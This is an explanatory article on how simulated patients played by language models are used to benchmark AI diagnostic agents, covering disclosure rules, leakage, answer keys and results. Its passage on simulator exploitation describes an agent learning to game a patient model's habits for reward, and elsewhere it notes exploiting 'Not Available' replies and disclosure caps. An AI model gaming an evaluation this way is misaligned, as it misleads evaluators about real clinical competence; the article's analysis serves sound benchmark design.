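# Simulated patients in tests of AI diagnostic agents: fidelity, case scripts and exploitation

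## What a simulated patient is and how a test encounter runs

A simulated patient is a language model that plays a patient. Researchers give it a written case and instruct it to answer as the person in that case would. The AI system being tested, called the diagnostic agent, interviews the simulated patient, orders tests and finally names a disease. A scoring model then compares that answer with the correct one. Such tests measure how well an AI system can reach a diagnosis through conversation, and they can run thousands of times without human volunteers to play the patient.

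In medical education, "simulated patient" often means a human actor, more exactly called a standardised patient, who has learned to portray a case the same way each time. Language models also stand in for people in tests outside medicine, such as customers of an online shop. The general term for all these stand-ins is "simulated user".

### What a written exam question leaves out

For years, researchers usually tested medical AI with written exam questions. The most common collection, MedQA, contains multiple-choice questions from the medical licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) report in *AgentClinic* that the best language-model score on such questions rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023. The passing score for humans is 60%, and an expert scores about 87%.

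Here is an invented question in that style. A 41-year-old teacher has had headaches and nausea for three weeks, most evenings and on waking. They clear by mid-morning at work. Her partner has the same headaches, and there is an old gas boiler in their kitchen. A blood test at an early appointment shows that 17% of her haemoglobin is carrying carbon monoxide. What is the diagnosis?

The diagnosis is carbon monoxide poisoning. It is obvious because whoever wrote the question had already picked out the partner and the boiler, run the one blood test that confirms it, and left out everything else the teacher might have mentioned about her month.

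A clinician seeing a woman with a headache must choose what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop, and each choice depends on the answers so far. Researchers call this sequential diagnosis. A clinician who guesses migraine early will ask about flashing lights and family history, and may never ask about the woman's partner. A written question that supplies the facts can show whether a model interprets them correctly, but not whether it would have found them.

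*AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) runs the same exam question as a simulated encounter and as a written question, which is one way to see the difference between them. For the encounter, the program divides the question's information among three models. The doctor model gets the patient's age and sex. A patient model gets the complaint, the medical history and habits such as smoking. A third model plays the clinical staff and holds any examination, laboratory or imaging results. The doctor model then has up to 20 turns to collect what it needs before it sees the final question. Separately, it answers the original question from its full text.

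The accuracy score is the share of questions a model answers correctly in conversation, multiplied by the ratio of that share to its share on the written version. A model that gets 80% on the written version and 60% in conversation scores 0.60 × (0.60 ÷ 0.80), or 0.45. The formula penalises a model for losing accuracy when it has to gather the facts itself. The conversational test still partly resembles an exam, because the final question comes with answer options that a doctor in a clinic would not have.

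### From actors to language models

Medical schools were using simulated patients to test students long before anyone used them to test software. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students move through a circuit of stations, performing a task at each while an observer marks them against a checklist or an overall rating. At many stations, the student interviews a standardised patient, an actor playing a patient. The student learns only what their questions bring out. Because the actor portrays the same case to everyone, examiners can compare students.

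Google used this format to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model its researchers built for diagnostic conversation. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Twenty people with OSCE experience, including medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, acted out 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the United Kingdom. For each scenario, an actor held two text chats of at most 20 minutes, one with a physician and one with AMIE, in random order and without knowing which was which. The physician and AMIE then each submitted a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses, and three specialists judged every case.

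AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. They were also longer than the physicians' lists, which averaged about five diagnoses, but AMIE was still more accurate when only the first diagnosis counted. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The physicians were not used to typing to patients in real time, so they probably performed below their best.

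In the same study, Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' chats. It did about as well as it had from its own interviews, and better than the physicians in both cases. AMIE's advantage therefore lay in interpreting the answers, since it and the physicians were roughly equal at asking the questions. This is a reason to test conversation, because a written exam tests only interpretation and could not have separated the two skills.

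AMIE had also trained by talking to patients played by a language model. Tu and colleagues had AMIE write patient histories from web searches about a disease, then play both the patient and the doctor. As the patient, it had to answer truthfully from the history. It also acted as a moderator, which decided when the conversation was over, and as a critic, which had the correct diagnosis and gave the doctor feedback. The doctor then tried again with the same patient. The researchers discarded conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis and trained the next version of AMIE on the rest. Each round of training produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 medical conditions, compared with 318 conversations in the study with actors.

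That difference in scale largely explains why language models came to play patients in tests as well as in practice. Actors need hiring, coaching and scheduling, and a developer may want to test a new version every week. Google still uses people too. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, actors returned for three visits each, and in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 real patients before urgent-care appointments. They chose real patients because these differ in ways actors do not fully capture, such as how anxious they are or how comfortable they are with medical language and computers. Even so, they refined that version of AMIE partly on conversations with simulated patients.

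### AgentClinic, step by step

Google did not release AMIE, but AgentClinic is an open test that anyone can run on any model. Schmidgall and colleagues first posted it in May 2024, and its patient has been a language model from the start. The journal version, *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026 with more models and a small group of physicians for comparison.

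Each encounter begins with a file. AgentClinic created its files from medical exam questions, using the language model GPT-4 to sort each question's contents into a fixed template and then checking the results by hand. The template has separate sections, including one for the case script, which contains the hidden facts the patient uses to answer, and one for the answer key. In AgentClinic, the answer key is the correct diagnosis. In other tests, it may also list questions the agent should ask or actions it should take.

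Four language models then play four roles.

The doctor is the diagnostic agent and the only one of the four under test. It receives a one-line objective, such as "evaluate the patient presenting with chest pain", and nothing else about the case.

The simulated patient receives the symptoms and medical history but not the diagnosis. Withholding the diagnosis is the simplest guard against leakage, in which the simulator gives the agent information about the answer that no real encounter would supply.

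The measurement agent holds the findings of physical examinations and tests. When the doctor requests an electrocardiogram or a chest X-ray, this model looks for the result in its part of the file and reports it.

The moderator is a language model that scores the outcome. It receives the correct diagnosis and the doctor model's final statement, and outputs only "yes" if they name the same disease or "no" if they don't. A simple text comparison would not work, because the doctor model may write "PE" where the answer key has "pulmonary embolism", or include the diagnosis within a paragraph of reasoning.

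In each interaction, the doctor sends a message and either the patient or the measurement agent replies. Most experiments allow 20 interactions. Requesting a test uses one, so each test leaves the doctor one fewer question to ask. After the last interaction, the doctor must commit to a diagnosis.

The patient's behavior also depends on a disclosure rule and a persona. The disclosure rule determines which facts the simulator reveals in reply to a given question. In AgentClinic, this is a loose instruction to respond as a real patient might. The persona sets how much the patient remembers, how simply they speak and what mood they are in. Schmidgall and colleagues, for example, made some of their patients distrust the doctor.

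Most later tests keep this loop but change parts of it. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), the patient replies "I don't know" whenever the case contains no answer, and the doctor names three candidate diagnoses after every turn, each with a confidence score, so readers can follow how the diagnosis develops. The benchmark in *EvoClinician* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a grade from 0 to 100. It also records how many turns the agent took and what its actions cost, so an agent that orders every available test no longer looks as good as one that asks the right question early.

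### An invented encounter

Suppose the case of the teacher with the headaches is a file in AgentClinic's style. The agent starts with the objective "evaluate the patient presenting with headaches" and cannot see the third column of the table.

| Turn | What the agent does | What the hidden file contains | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what has been troubling her | Headache and nausea for three weeks, most evenings and on waking | Bad headaches for about three weeks, and she feels sick with them |
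| 2 | Asks about fever, a stiff neck and changes in vision | None of these | No to all three |
| 3 | Orders a fingertip oxygen reading | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | Asks whether anything makes the headaches better or worse | Clear by mid-morning at work | She is usually fine by the middle of the morning, once she is at school |
| 5 | Asks whether anyone at home has the same trouble | Partner has the same headaches | Yes, her partner does |
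| 6 | Orders a blood test for carbon monoxide | 17% of haemoglobin carries carbon monoxide | 17% |

The agent now stops and writes that the most likely explanation is carbon monoxide toxicity from a heating appliance. The key contains the words "carbon monoxide poisoning". The moderator answers yes, and the agent has solved the case with 14 interactions left.

The file also lists the old gas boiler, but it never came up, so the agent inferred a heating appliance without being told of one. A patient model that volunteered more information might have mentioned the boiler at turn 5, which would have made the case much easier even with the same file.

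The reading at turn 3 is misleading, as it could be with a real patient. An ordinary fingertip sensor cannot distinguish haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide from haemoglobin carrying oxygen, so the reassuring 98% means very little here. An agent that took it at face value and stopped would probably have said migraine, and the moderator would have answered no. The same model might well have got the written version right, because it would have failed here by not asking the question at turn 4, not through a lack of medical knowledge.

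AgentClinic's score also does not depend on how the agent reached its diagnosis. An agent that guessed "carbon monoxide" after turn 1 would have received the same mark as this one, and so would an agent that went on to order a brain scan and used all 20 interactions.

### What AgentClinic found

The benchmark has several sets of cases. The core set has 215 cases from questions in the MedQA collection. Another set comes from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. A further 120 cases come from the case challenges of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which include medical images and diagnoses confirmed by pathology. Another 260 specialist cases, across nine fields, come from a different exam collection. A multilingual set has 749 cases across seven languages, which GPT-4 translated and native speakers corrected.

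With GPT-4 as the patient, Schmidgall and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model on the core set, at 62.1%. GPT-4 reached 51.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. The hospital records were harder, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.9% on them. Newer models have long since overtaken these models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now useful only for showing how the test behaves.

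Three physicians worked under the same rules and averaged 54%. This figure is not a reliable measure of human performance, because its margin is 28.5 points either way, a range that includes eight of the eleven models. Schmidgall and colleagues warn against generalising from three people. The physicians were also typing questions to GPT-4, which is not how they usually meet patients.

The strongest justification for interactive testing was that accuracy on the written MedQA questions only weakly predicted accuracy in the interactive version. Some models fell to less than a tenth of their written score. Eleven models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely, and some may have seen MedQA questions in training, which would inflate their written scores by amounts that nobody can check. Still, the drop was large, and the models ranked differently in the two versions.

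Schmidgall and colleagues took a sample of cases with GPT-4 as the doctor and checked the transcripts by hand to see how many of the relevant facts it had uncovered. It found 67% on average, 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in those it got wrong. Missing facts are therefore associated with wrong diagnoses, but the nine-point gap is modest, and an agent can evidently be right with a third of the relevant facts missing or wrong after finding most of them.

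Changing the limit on interactions had a much bigger effect. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with 20 interactions, 38% with 15 and 25% with 10, partly because it often ran out of turns before giving any diagnosis. Accuracy also fell when the limit was raised, to 48% with 25 interactions and 43% with 30, perhaps because these models handled long conversations poorly.

With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy also varied with the model playing the patient: it was 52% with GPT-4, 48% with the older GPT-3.5, and 46% with Mixtral. GPT-4's lead over the other two amounts to roughly nine to thirteen of the 215 cases. Schmidgall and colleagues give the 52% a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 58%, which includes all three figures, so the differences are weak evidence that the patient model matters. But the doctor and the cases were the same each time. Schmidgall and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5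 tended to repeat the question in its answer, while GPT-4 more often added a new detail, and they recommend testing every agent against several patient models.

The project's web page, *AgentClinic* (2026), concludes from the fall in scores that written tests "dramatically overestimate clinical competence". Later results suggest some caution about treating these scores as a measure of competence. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, ran newer models through AgentClinic. GPT-4.1 got 1.4% on the core set, but on a separate collection of difficult written medical questions it did better than any other stand-alone model they tried. The reason for its low score is clearest in the NEJM cases. When the image came at the start, GPT-4.1 used up its turns without giving a diagnosis in 93.3% of them. MedGemma, a medical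 model from Google, failed to answer a single case in any of the sets.

Knowing when to stop and reach a conclusion is a clinical skill, but a failure this complete looks more like a model that did not follow the test's format than one that cannot recognise a disease. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two, so the share of cases without an answer should appear beside every such score, as it does in the study by Liu and colleagues. Their best result on the core set, 60.3%, came from an agent system built around the model Llama-4, with access to tools such as a web browser. Llama-4 alone reached 51.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

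AgentClinic has since become part of larger benchmark collections. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes it in an open suite of 30 medical benchmarks and compares 61 models on the suite. It keeps the 20-turn limit and the yes-or-no judge, and the doctor model ends the interview by writing "DIAGNOSIS READY". Only one other benchmark of the 30 involves an exchange over several turns, so the suite still consists mostly of written questions, despite the criticism of that format.

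### Three separate questions

An agent's score with simulated patients, say 60%, depends on the agent, the patient model, the case, and how the patient model and the case fit together. People tend to raise several doubts about these tests at once, but the doubts are easier to settle one at a time.

Fidelity is how closely the simulator resembles real patients. A real teacher with headaches might ramble, play down the nausea, or not know that her partner has been feeling ill. When three clinicians rated 20 AgentClinic conversations for realism, the patients averaged 6.7 out of 10, with complaints that they were wordy and kept repeating the doctor's questions. Low fidelity is a worry, but it does not by itself make a test useless, because a test with stilted patients might still rank agents in the right order. Users of a score mostly care about its predictive validity, which is how well results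 with simulated patients forecast results with people.

A case script can distort an agent's score even when the simulated patient is perfectly lifelike. Nearly every case in these tests contains a disease to find, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. Of the 159 scenarios in AMIE's study with actors, only ten were mainly about patients with no new condition of concern. An agent that always suspects something serious will do well on such tests, but in a clinic the same habit would send many people for tests they do not need.

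Simulator exploitation means raising a score by using habits of the simulator that real patients do not share. Suppose a patient model tends to recite its whole script whenever someone asks it to "say more about home". An agent trained on that model over thousands of conversations, with a reward for each correct diagnosis, could learn to open every conversation with those words. Its score would rise, but it would be no better at talking to real patients. This requires no intent on the agent's part, because training strengthens whatever earned the reward. The risk is greatest when the same kind of simulated patient is used for both training and testing, because the test would then reward the behaviour the agent learned in training.

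## How the simulator decides what to reveal

How much of its script a patient model reveals depends largely on its disclosure rule. If the agent asks the teacher with the headaches "How are things at home?", the patient model could mention her partner's headaches and the gas boiler, or reply that things are fine. If the agent asks whether she has felt dizzy, the model has to answer even though the script doesn't mention dizziness, and a careless reply can lead the agent to pursue the wrong disease.

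### Free answers

Under the loosest rule, which is roughly the one AgentClinic uses, the model gets its script and an instruction to respond as a patient would. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "idealized patient", which tends to give an accurate, orderly and complete history as soon as the doctor asks. One broad question then gets information that would otherwise take several narrow ones, so a high score may reflect the patient's talkativeness more than the doctor's interviewing skill.

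Patient models also make things up. Mansouri and colleagues had the model Llama-3.1-70B play patients who were forgetful, anxious or hard to follow. When nothing checked its replies, it invented symptoms 24.2% of the time. A model told to sound confused may add a sore leg that isn't in the record, and the agent cannot tell this invented symptom from a scripted one. Such instructions encourage invention, so a model playing a plain, cooperative patient would probably invent less.

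### Three facts at a time

*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAQuE, a benchmark with 3,000 simulated patients. GPT-4o broke each patient's history into single facts, and in each turn the patient model may use at most three that are relevant to the question. The interview lasts at most ten rounds, so no interviewer can collect more than 30 facts.

GPT-5 then makes the diagnosis from every transcript, so an agent that asks poor questions can't make up for them with good reasoning. GPT-5 diagnosed 40.4% of cases correctly from the patient's opening complaint alone and 85.2% from the whole history. When GPT-4o asked the questions, GPT-5 reached 69.2%, almost two-thirds of the way between those figures, although GPT-4o had uncovered only 37% of the relevant facts. GPT-4 had uncovered 67% under AgentClinic's looser instruction. The cap explains only part of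 that gap, because the two tests use different cases and count facts differently, and AgentClinic allows more turns.

The cap is weak because it treats all questions alike. A real patient who hears "What's been going on?" may talk for a minute and mention eight things. Under the cap, a simulated patient stops at three, and the patient model picks which three. An agent that starts with a broad question, as a doctor usually would, therefore learns little from it. An agent could also get around the cap and collect a good part of the file by saying "tell me more" ten times.

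Strictly limiting what the patient reveals also achieves little if the opening statement already contains the answer. In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's AI doctor with a patient model that may release only facts from the case record, and only in reply to a targeted question. For comparison, GPT-5 with a basic prompt averaged less than one exchange with the patient per case and still diagnosed 86.6% of 254 cases correctly. The company's system averaged about 12 exchanges and got 91.3%. Most of these cases evidently needed no interview, so the test can show little about how well an agent asks questions. A score from the opening statement alone, like the 40.4% in MAQuE, shows how much an agent still has to find out by questioning.

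### Symptoms that are missing from the script

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) sets fixed rules for questions the script can't answer. It turns 1,387 written cases, mostly from exams and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, into records with 24 slots for symptoms, history, test results and so on. If the record contains the answer, the patient model's reply must agree with it. If it doesn't, the patient says they don't know, unless the doctor asked about a symptom, in which case the patient says no.

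To choose a patient model, Mohamed and colleagues had three candidates each hold 100 conversations with a fixed doctor model and scored them against these rules. They repeated the comparison with two other doctor models, and DeepSeek-Chat came first or close to it every time. When they then kept GPT-4o as the doctor and changed only the patient model on 100 cases, accuracy stayed within two percentage points. In AgentClinic, the same kind of swap changed accuracy by six points. Both experiments were too small to settle whether fixed rules reduce the patient model's effect on the score, but it makes sense that they would.

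Answering "no" about every symptom missing from the script can produce false denials, because exam writers list the symptoms that help with the diagnosis and leave out others the patient would have had. For example, dizziness is common in carbon monoxide poisoning, but the script for the patient, a teacher, doesn't mention it, so she denies it. An agent that reasons correctly will then count her denial as evidence against the right diagnosis.

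The patient model also has to select the rule that applies to each question. The simulated patient answers no to "Do you get breathless on the stairs?" because it is about a symptom, but says she isn't sure when asked "How far can you walk?", although both questions cover much the same information.

Agents did much worse in these interviews than when they read the same records. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 31.6%. Most of the drop probably came from questions it never asked, since it elicited only about 10% of the record and ended nine out of ten conversations early. False denials by the simulated patient would also lower the score, and accuracy alone can't separate the two effects.

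### A second model that checks the replies

Mansouri and colleagues deal with invented symptoms by splitting the simulated patient into a generator and a verifier. The generator writes each reply using the patient's record, the conversation so far and the persona, but doesn't have the diagnosis. The verifier has the diagnosis and checks every reply before the agent sees it.

It first breaks the reply into single medical claims, such as "patient takes a diabetes medication", and discards hesitation and expressions of feeling. For each claim, it looks up the five closest entries in an index of medical terms, which Mansouri and colleagues built from a thesaurus kept by the US National Library of Medicine. The entries include details such as a drug's class, and those from this patient's record are marked.

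A claim passes if one of the closest entries is in the record, or if the details match. A patient who takes a drug for high blood pressure can therefore say "my blood pressure pill" without naming it. A claim too vague to match anything, such as "I feel weird", also passes, because it can't be checked. The verifier treats any other claim as a fabrication, and the generator tries again, up to twice, with a note on what was wrong.

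The verifier also checks for hints at the diagnosis and contradictions with earlier replies. It allows a patient to hide something in the record only if the persona calls for it. For example, a patient whose persona includes shame about drinking can deny it at first.

With this check, the rate of invention fell from 24.2% to 6.7%. A simpler check, using a written instruction without the index, reduced it only to 17.8%. Realism ratings fell from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. Agents lost 15 to 25 points of accuracy with difficult patients, and because the facts hardly change, Mansouri and colleagues can attribute this loss to how those patients communicated.

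The generator and the verifier were the same Llama model, so they might have been prone to the same errors. Replacing both with a Qwen model gave a similar rate, 7.1%, but that model was also checking its own output. The verifier's results on 200 expert-labelled claims are more reassuring, since it caught 90% of the fabrications among them.

The verifier enforces agreement with the record, which never describes an illness completely. If the teacher said she had been dizzy, which her record doesn't mention, the reply would fail the check just as a made-up broken leg would. VeriSim therefore reduces invented details but still has MedRoundsQA's problem of false denials.

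### Microsoft's Gatekeeper

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) gives the diagnosis to the model that talks to the agent, while VeriSim hides it from that model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how SDBench was built from 304 consecutive case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The reports come from clinicopathological conferences, where doctors work through a difficult real case in front of colleagues, and each is several pages long.

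An encounter opens with two or three sentences. One opening describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, which antimicrobial drugs had not helped. The agent can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but it can diagnose only once.

The Gatekeeper, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini), reads the whole case file and answers every request, combining the roles that AgentClinic divides between a patient agent and a measurement agent. Physicians devised its rules. It releases what a clinician could properly learn from the question or test, and it does not interpret results or give hints. It rejects vague requests, so an agent must order a "CBC" (a complete blood count) rather than "blood work". It releases a finding that alone proves a particular disease only when the agent orders the exact test that would show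 it.

SDBench's Gatekeeper replies in clinical language, much like a hospital record. Nori and colleagues call it an "oracle" about the patient, and Gong and colleagues criticise the design for treating the patient as a static source of information. The Gatekeeper is a simulated patient only in a loose sense, but SDBench handles disclosure more thoroughly than most tests with more conversational patients.

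Another model, the Judge (OpenAI's o3), scores the final diagnosis using the case file and a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A 5 means the diagnosis matches the published one or is more specific. A 4 means a minor detail is missing or slightly wrong, but treatment would hardly change. A 3 means the diagnosis has the right general type of disease but a serious error, such as the wrong cause, or names the right disease alongside an unrelated one. Only 4 and 5 count as correct, so an agent that hedges by adding an unrelated disease is marked wrong.

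Microsoft's physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, half from the company's best agent and half from human doctors. The physicians disagreed with the Judge's grades on five, and thought four of those grades were too strict.

SDBench, like the benchmark in *EvoClinician*, puts a price on each encounter. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the agent orders a test. A language model converts each test into a standard billing code, and the price comes from a list that a large US health system published in 2023.

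### What "Not Available" gave away

In early pilots, physicians and models often asked the Gatekeeper for details that the published case didn't include, and it replied "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this reply showed agents which requests departed from the original case and discouraged reasonable alternative lines of enquiry.

A reply of "Not Available" can be strong evidence against a diagnosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient has a certain disease, and orders the test that would confirm it. Suppose also that case reports include this test 95% of the time when the disease is the answer and 20% of the time when it isn't. The agent will then get "Not Available" 5% of the time when the patient has the disease and 80% of the time when the patient doesn't. After that reply, the chance of the disease falls from 50% to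 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%, though the agent has learned no clinical facts about the patient.

Doctors in a clinic get no such clue, because the laboratory runs the test and returns a result. The same leak can occur when a patient model says "I don't know" because its file has no answer, as in MeDxAgent and, for anything other than symptoms, in MedRoundsQA. Real patients also say "I don't know", but how often they say it doesn't depend on what a case writer chose to include.

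Nori and colleagues solved this by having the Gatekeeper invent the missing findings. If an agent orders a test that isn't in the file, the Gatekeeper now returns a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without indicating that it is synthetic.

### What invented findings cost

When the Gatekeeper invents a result for a test that was never run, a reviewer has no real result to compare it with and can judge only whether it is plausible. Real patients also have odd results, such as a mild anaemia unrelated to the illness or a harmless shadow on a scan. The Gatekeeper supplies what the test would probably have found, so its invented results are likely to include fewer of these oddities, which makes cases easier to solve.

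The Gatekeeper also has access to the diagnosis when it invents test results. Suppose the teacher's agent orders a blood lactate level, which isn't in her file. Carbon monoxide poisoning can raise lactate, so a model given the diagnosis may well return a raised value, even though the real teacher's level might have been normal. The agent would then be closer to the right diagnosis because of an invented result. This is also leakage, though much harder to spot than a patient naming the disease. If the Gatekeeper instead returned a normal value for every unlisted test, it would repeat the false denials of MedRoundsQA in its lab results.

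Invented results can also make agents harder to compare. Two agents that order the same unlisted test may get different results, and so face slightly different patients, unless the designers store each invented result and reuse it. Agents that order many tests will also tend to receive more invented results than cautious ones.

Inventing findings is probably still better than replying "Not Available", which rewards agents for inferring things from what the case file leaves out. But a score would be easier to interpret if it were reported with the share of replies that the Gatekeeper invented.

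### Zero leaks in 508 replies

Nori and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented. The physicians looked for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretation beyond the bare result, and decisive findings that came out too early. They flagged eight replies as possible problems but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

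The review found no leaks in 508 replies, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true leak rate of up to about 0.6%. If each reply independently has a probability *p* of containing a leak, the chance of finding none in 508 replies is (1 − *p*)^508, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0059.

At that upper limit of 0.59% per reply, an encounter with 20 independent replies has about an 11% chance of containing at least one leak (1 − (1 − 0.0059)^20). If all 304 cases ran to 20 replies, up to 34 would be expected to contain a leak. Leaks would probably cluster in particular cases, such as those with a very distinctive finding, so fewer encounters would contain one.

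The review's results are consistent with at most 34 leaks, and the true number may well be zero. Even 34 leaks could not explain a 60-point gap between an agent and a group of physicians. Leaks could matter when two agents are three or four points apart, or about ten cases, if one agent uses them better than the other.

The more serious limit is that the physicians judged replies one at a time. "Not Available" contains no hint of a diagnosis, so it would have passed this review, but it was the leak that made Nori and colleagues redesign the Gatekeeper. To find that kind of leak, testers have to run the same agent on the same cases, change how the Gatekeeper handles unlisted requests, and compare the scores. SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* reports that Microsoft is releasing SDBench as open source, though only for selected journal cases,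 so outsiders can now try this on part of the benchmark.

### How MAI-DxO scored

Microsoft built SDBench and an agent to run on it, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one tracks the cost and one checks the others' work. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. In the results Nori and colleagues reported in 2025, the language model was o3.

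| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without reference materials | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians were generalists from the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience, and they typed their requests to the same Gatekeeper. They worked only on the 56 most recent cases, on which the AI agents did slightly better than on the full set. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The ban also took away tools that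 doctors use every day. In practice, generalists would often refer such cases to a specialist.

Microsoft's later study, which *Science* published on October 22, 2026, relaxed the ban. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO got 83.2% of the 304 journal cases right, while generalist physicians got 36.1%. On 325 cases from a database of emergency department visits, MAI-DxO got 80.3% right and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials for both sets. Lapid, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, lists textbooks and the internet but doesn't say whether AI chatbots were allowed.

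Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026) reported that physicians working without references got 22.3% of the journal cases right, close to the 2025 figure of 19.9%. Access to references raised physicians' accuracy by about 14 points. MAI-DxO was nearly four times as accurate as physicians without references and just over twice as accurate as those with them.

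Most of the panel's lead came from the model it ran on. The 2026 version used GPT-5, which scored 78.9% on the journal cases by itself with a short prompt, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. On the emergency cases, it didn't significantly change accuracy or cost.

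The emergency cases are more ordinary than the journal's, but they pose the same disclosure problem. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that when a record has no answer, the model supplying the information may make one up. Clinicians also reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the diagnosis in 13.

### What a patient would have volunteered

Rules that prevent leakage can also stop the simulator from mentioning things a real person would say without prompting. The table shows how the teacher with the headaches would probably reply in each test.

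| Test | "How are things at home?" | "Have you felt dizzy?" |
|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic | Perhaps the partner's headaches and the boiler together | Whatever the patient model improvises |
| MAQuE | At most three facts about home | Up to the patient model, since the cap does not cover gaps in the script |
| MedRoundsQA | An answer from the record | No |
| VeriSim | An answer from the record, after the verifier's check | No, or something vague, because a yes would fail the check |
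| SDBench | Probably a refusal, because the question is too vague | An invented answer that fits carbon monoxide poisoning |

Asked the open question about home, many people would mention that their partner has also been ill. In SDBench the agent learns this only if it asks about the partner's health, so it does better to replace one open question with a long list of specific ones. The pricing encourages this, since fifty questions cost the same $300 as one, and the AI agents' instructions let them send several questions in a single turn. The physicians, who typed their questions in a chat window, asked an average of 6.6 per case. Part of the gap between them and the agents may therefore come from a format that favors whoever can type many questions without tiring, although this seems unlikely to explain most of it.

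The Gatekeeper can also be more forthcoming than a real patient. One SDBench case concerns a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked directly whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer. The Gatekeeper confirmed it, though a real patient might have denied it, and MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis for $795.

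## How expert-written cases and answer keys shape the score

A simulator works from a file that somebody wrote, however carefully it releases the information. The writer's judgement affects the score through the choice of cases, the facts and wording of each case, the answer that counts as correct, and the steps an agent must take to pass. Two good doctors could write different files for the teacher with the headaches, and the same agent could pass one and fail the other.

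Clinicians made all four decisions in *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A group of 35 from Canada and China wrote the benchmark's 333 tasks. The best model diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly but passed only 29.4% of the tasks, because passing also required asking particular questions and taking particular actions.

### Working backwards from a disease

A KlinikeBench author first chooses a disease, then picks the patient's findings from those suggested by a database that links diseases to their known symptoms and signs. The author adds details that set the case apart from similar diseases and writes the patient's history and way of speaking. A language model helps with wording and format. Finally, the author watches an AI doctor interview the simulated patient, corrects replies that are inconsistent or give too much away, and runs the interview again.

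Case authors also list the symptoms the patient does not have. They can't assume that a symptom is absent just because the database doesn't link it to the disease. This improves on MedRoundsQA, where the patient denies every symptom missing from the script. But authors can rule out only the symptoms they think of, and the patient model still has to improvise the rest.

Working backwards from a diagnosis tends to produce patients with few unrelated problems, because the writer takes most of their findings from a list for that disease. A real person with carbon monoxide poisoning may also have hay fever and back pain, and may be more worried about the back pain.

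The method also affects how often each disease appears. The 333 tasks cover 304 diagnoses, and 278 of those appear only once. A common infection therefore counts about as much as a disorder that a family doctor might see once in a career. The score is closer to an average over diseases than an average over patients, so an agent could do much better or worse in a clinic where a few complaints account for most visits.

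In tests of triage, where the AI decides how urgently someone needs care, the share of emergencies matters in the same way. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* used 50 written cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care. An AI that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The six models tested averaged 89%, but they recognised emergencies more reliably than cases that could wait, so they would probably have scored lower on a set with fewer emergencies.

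### Four conditions for a pass

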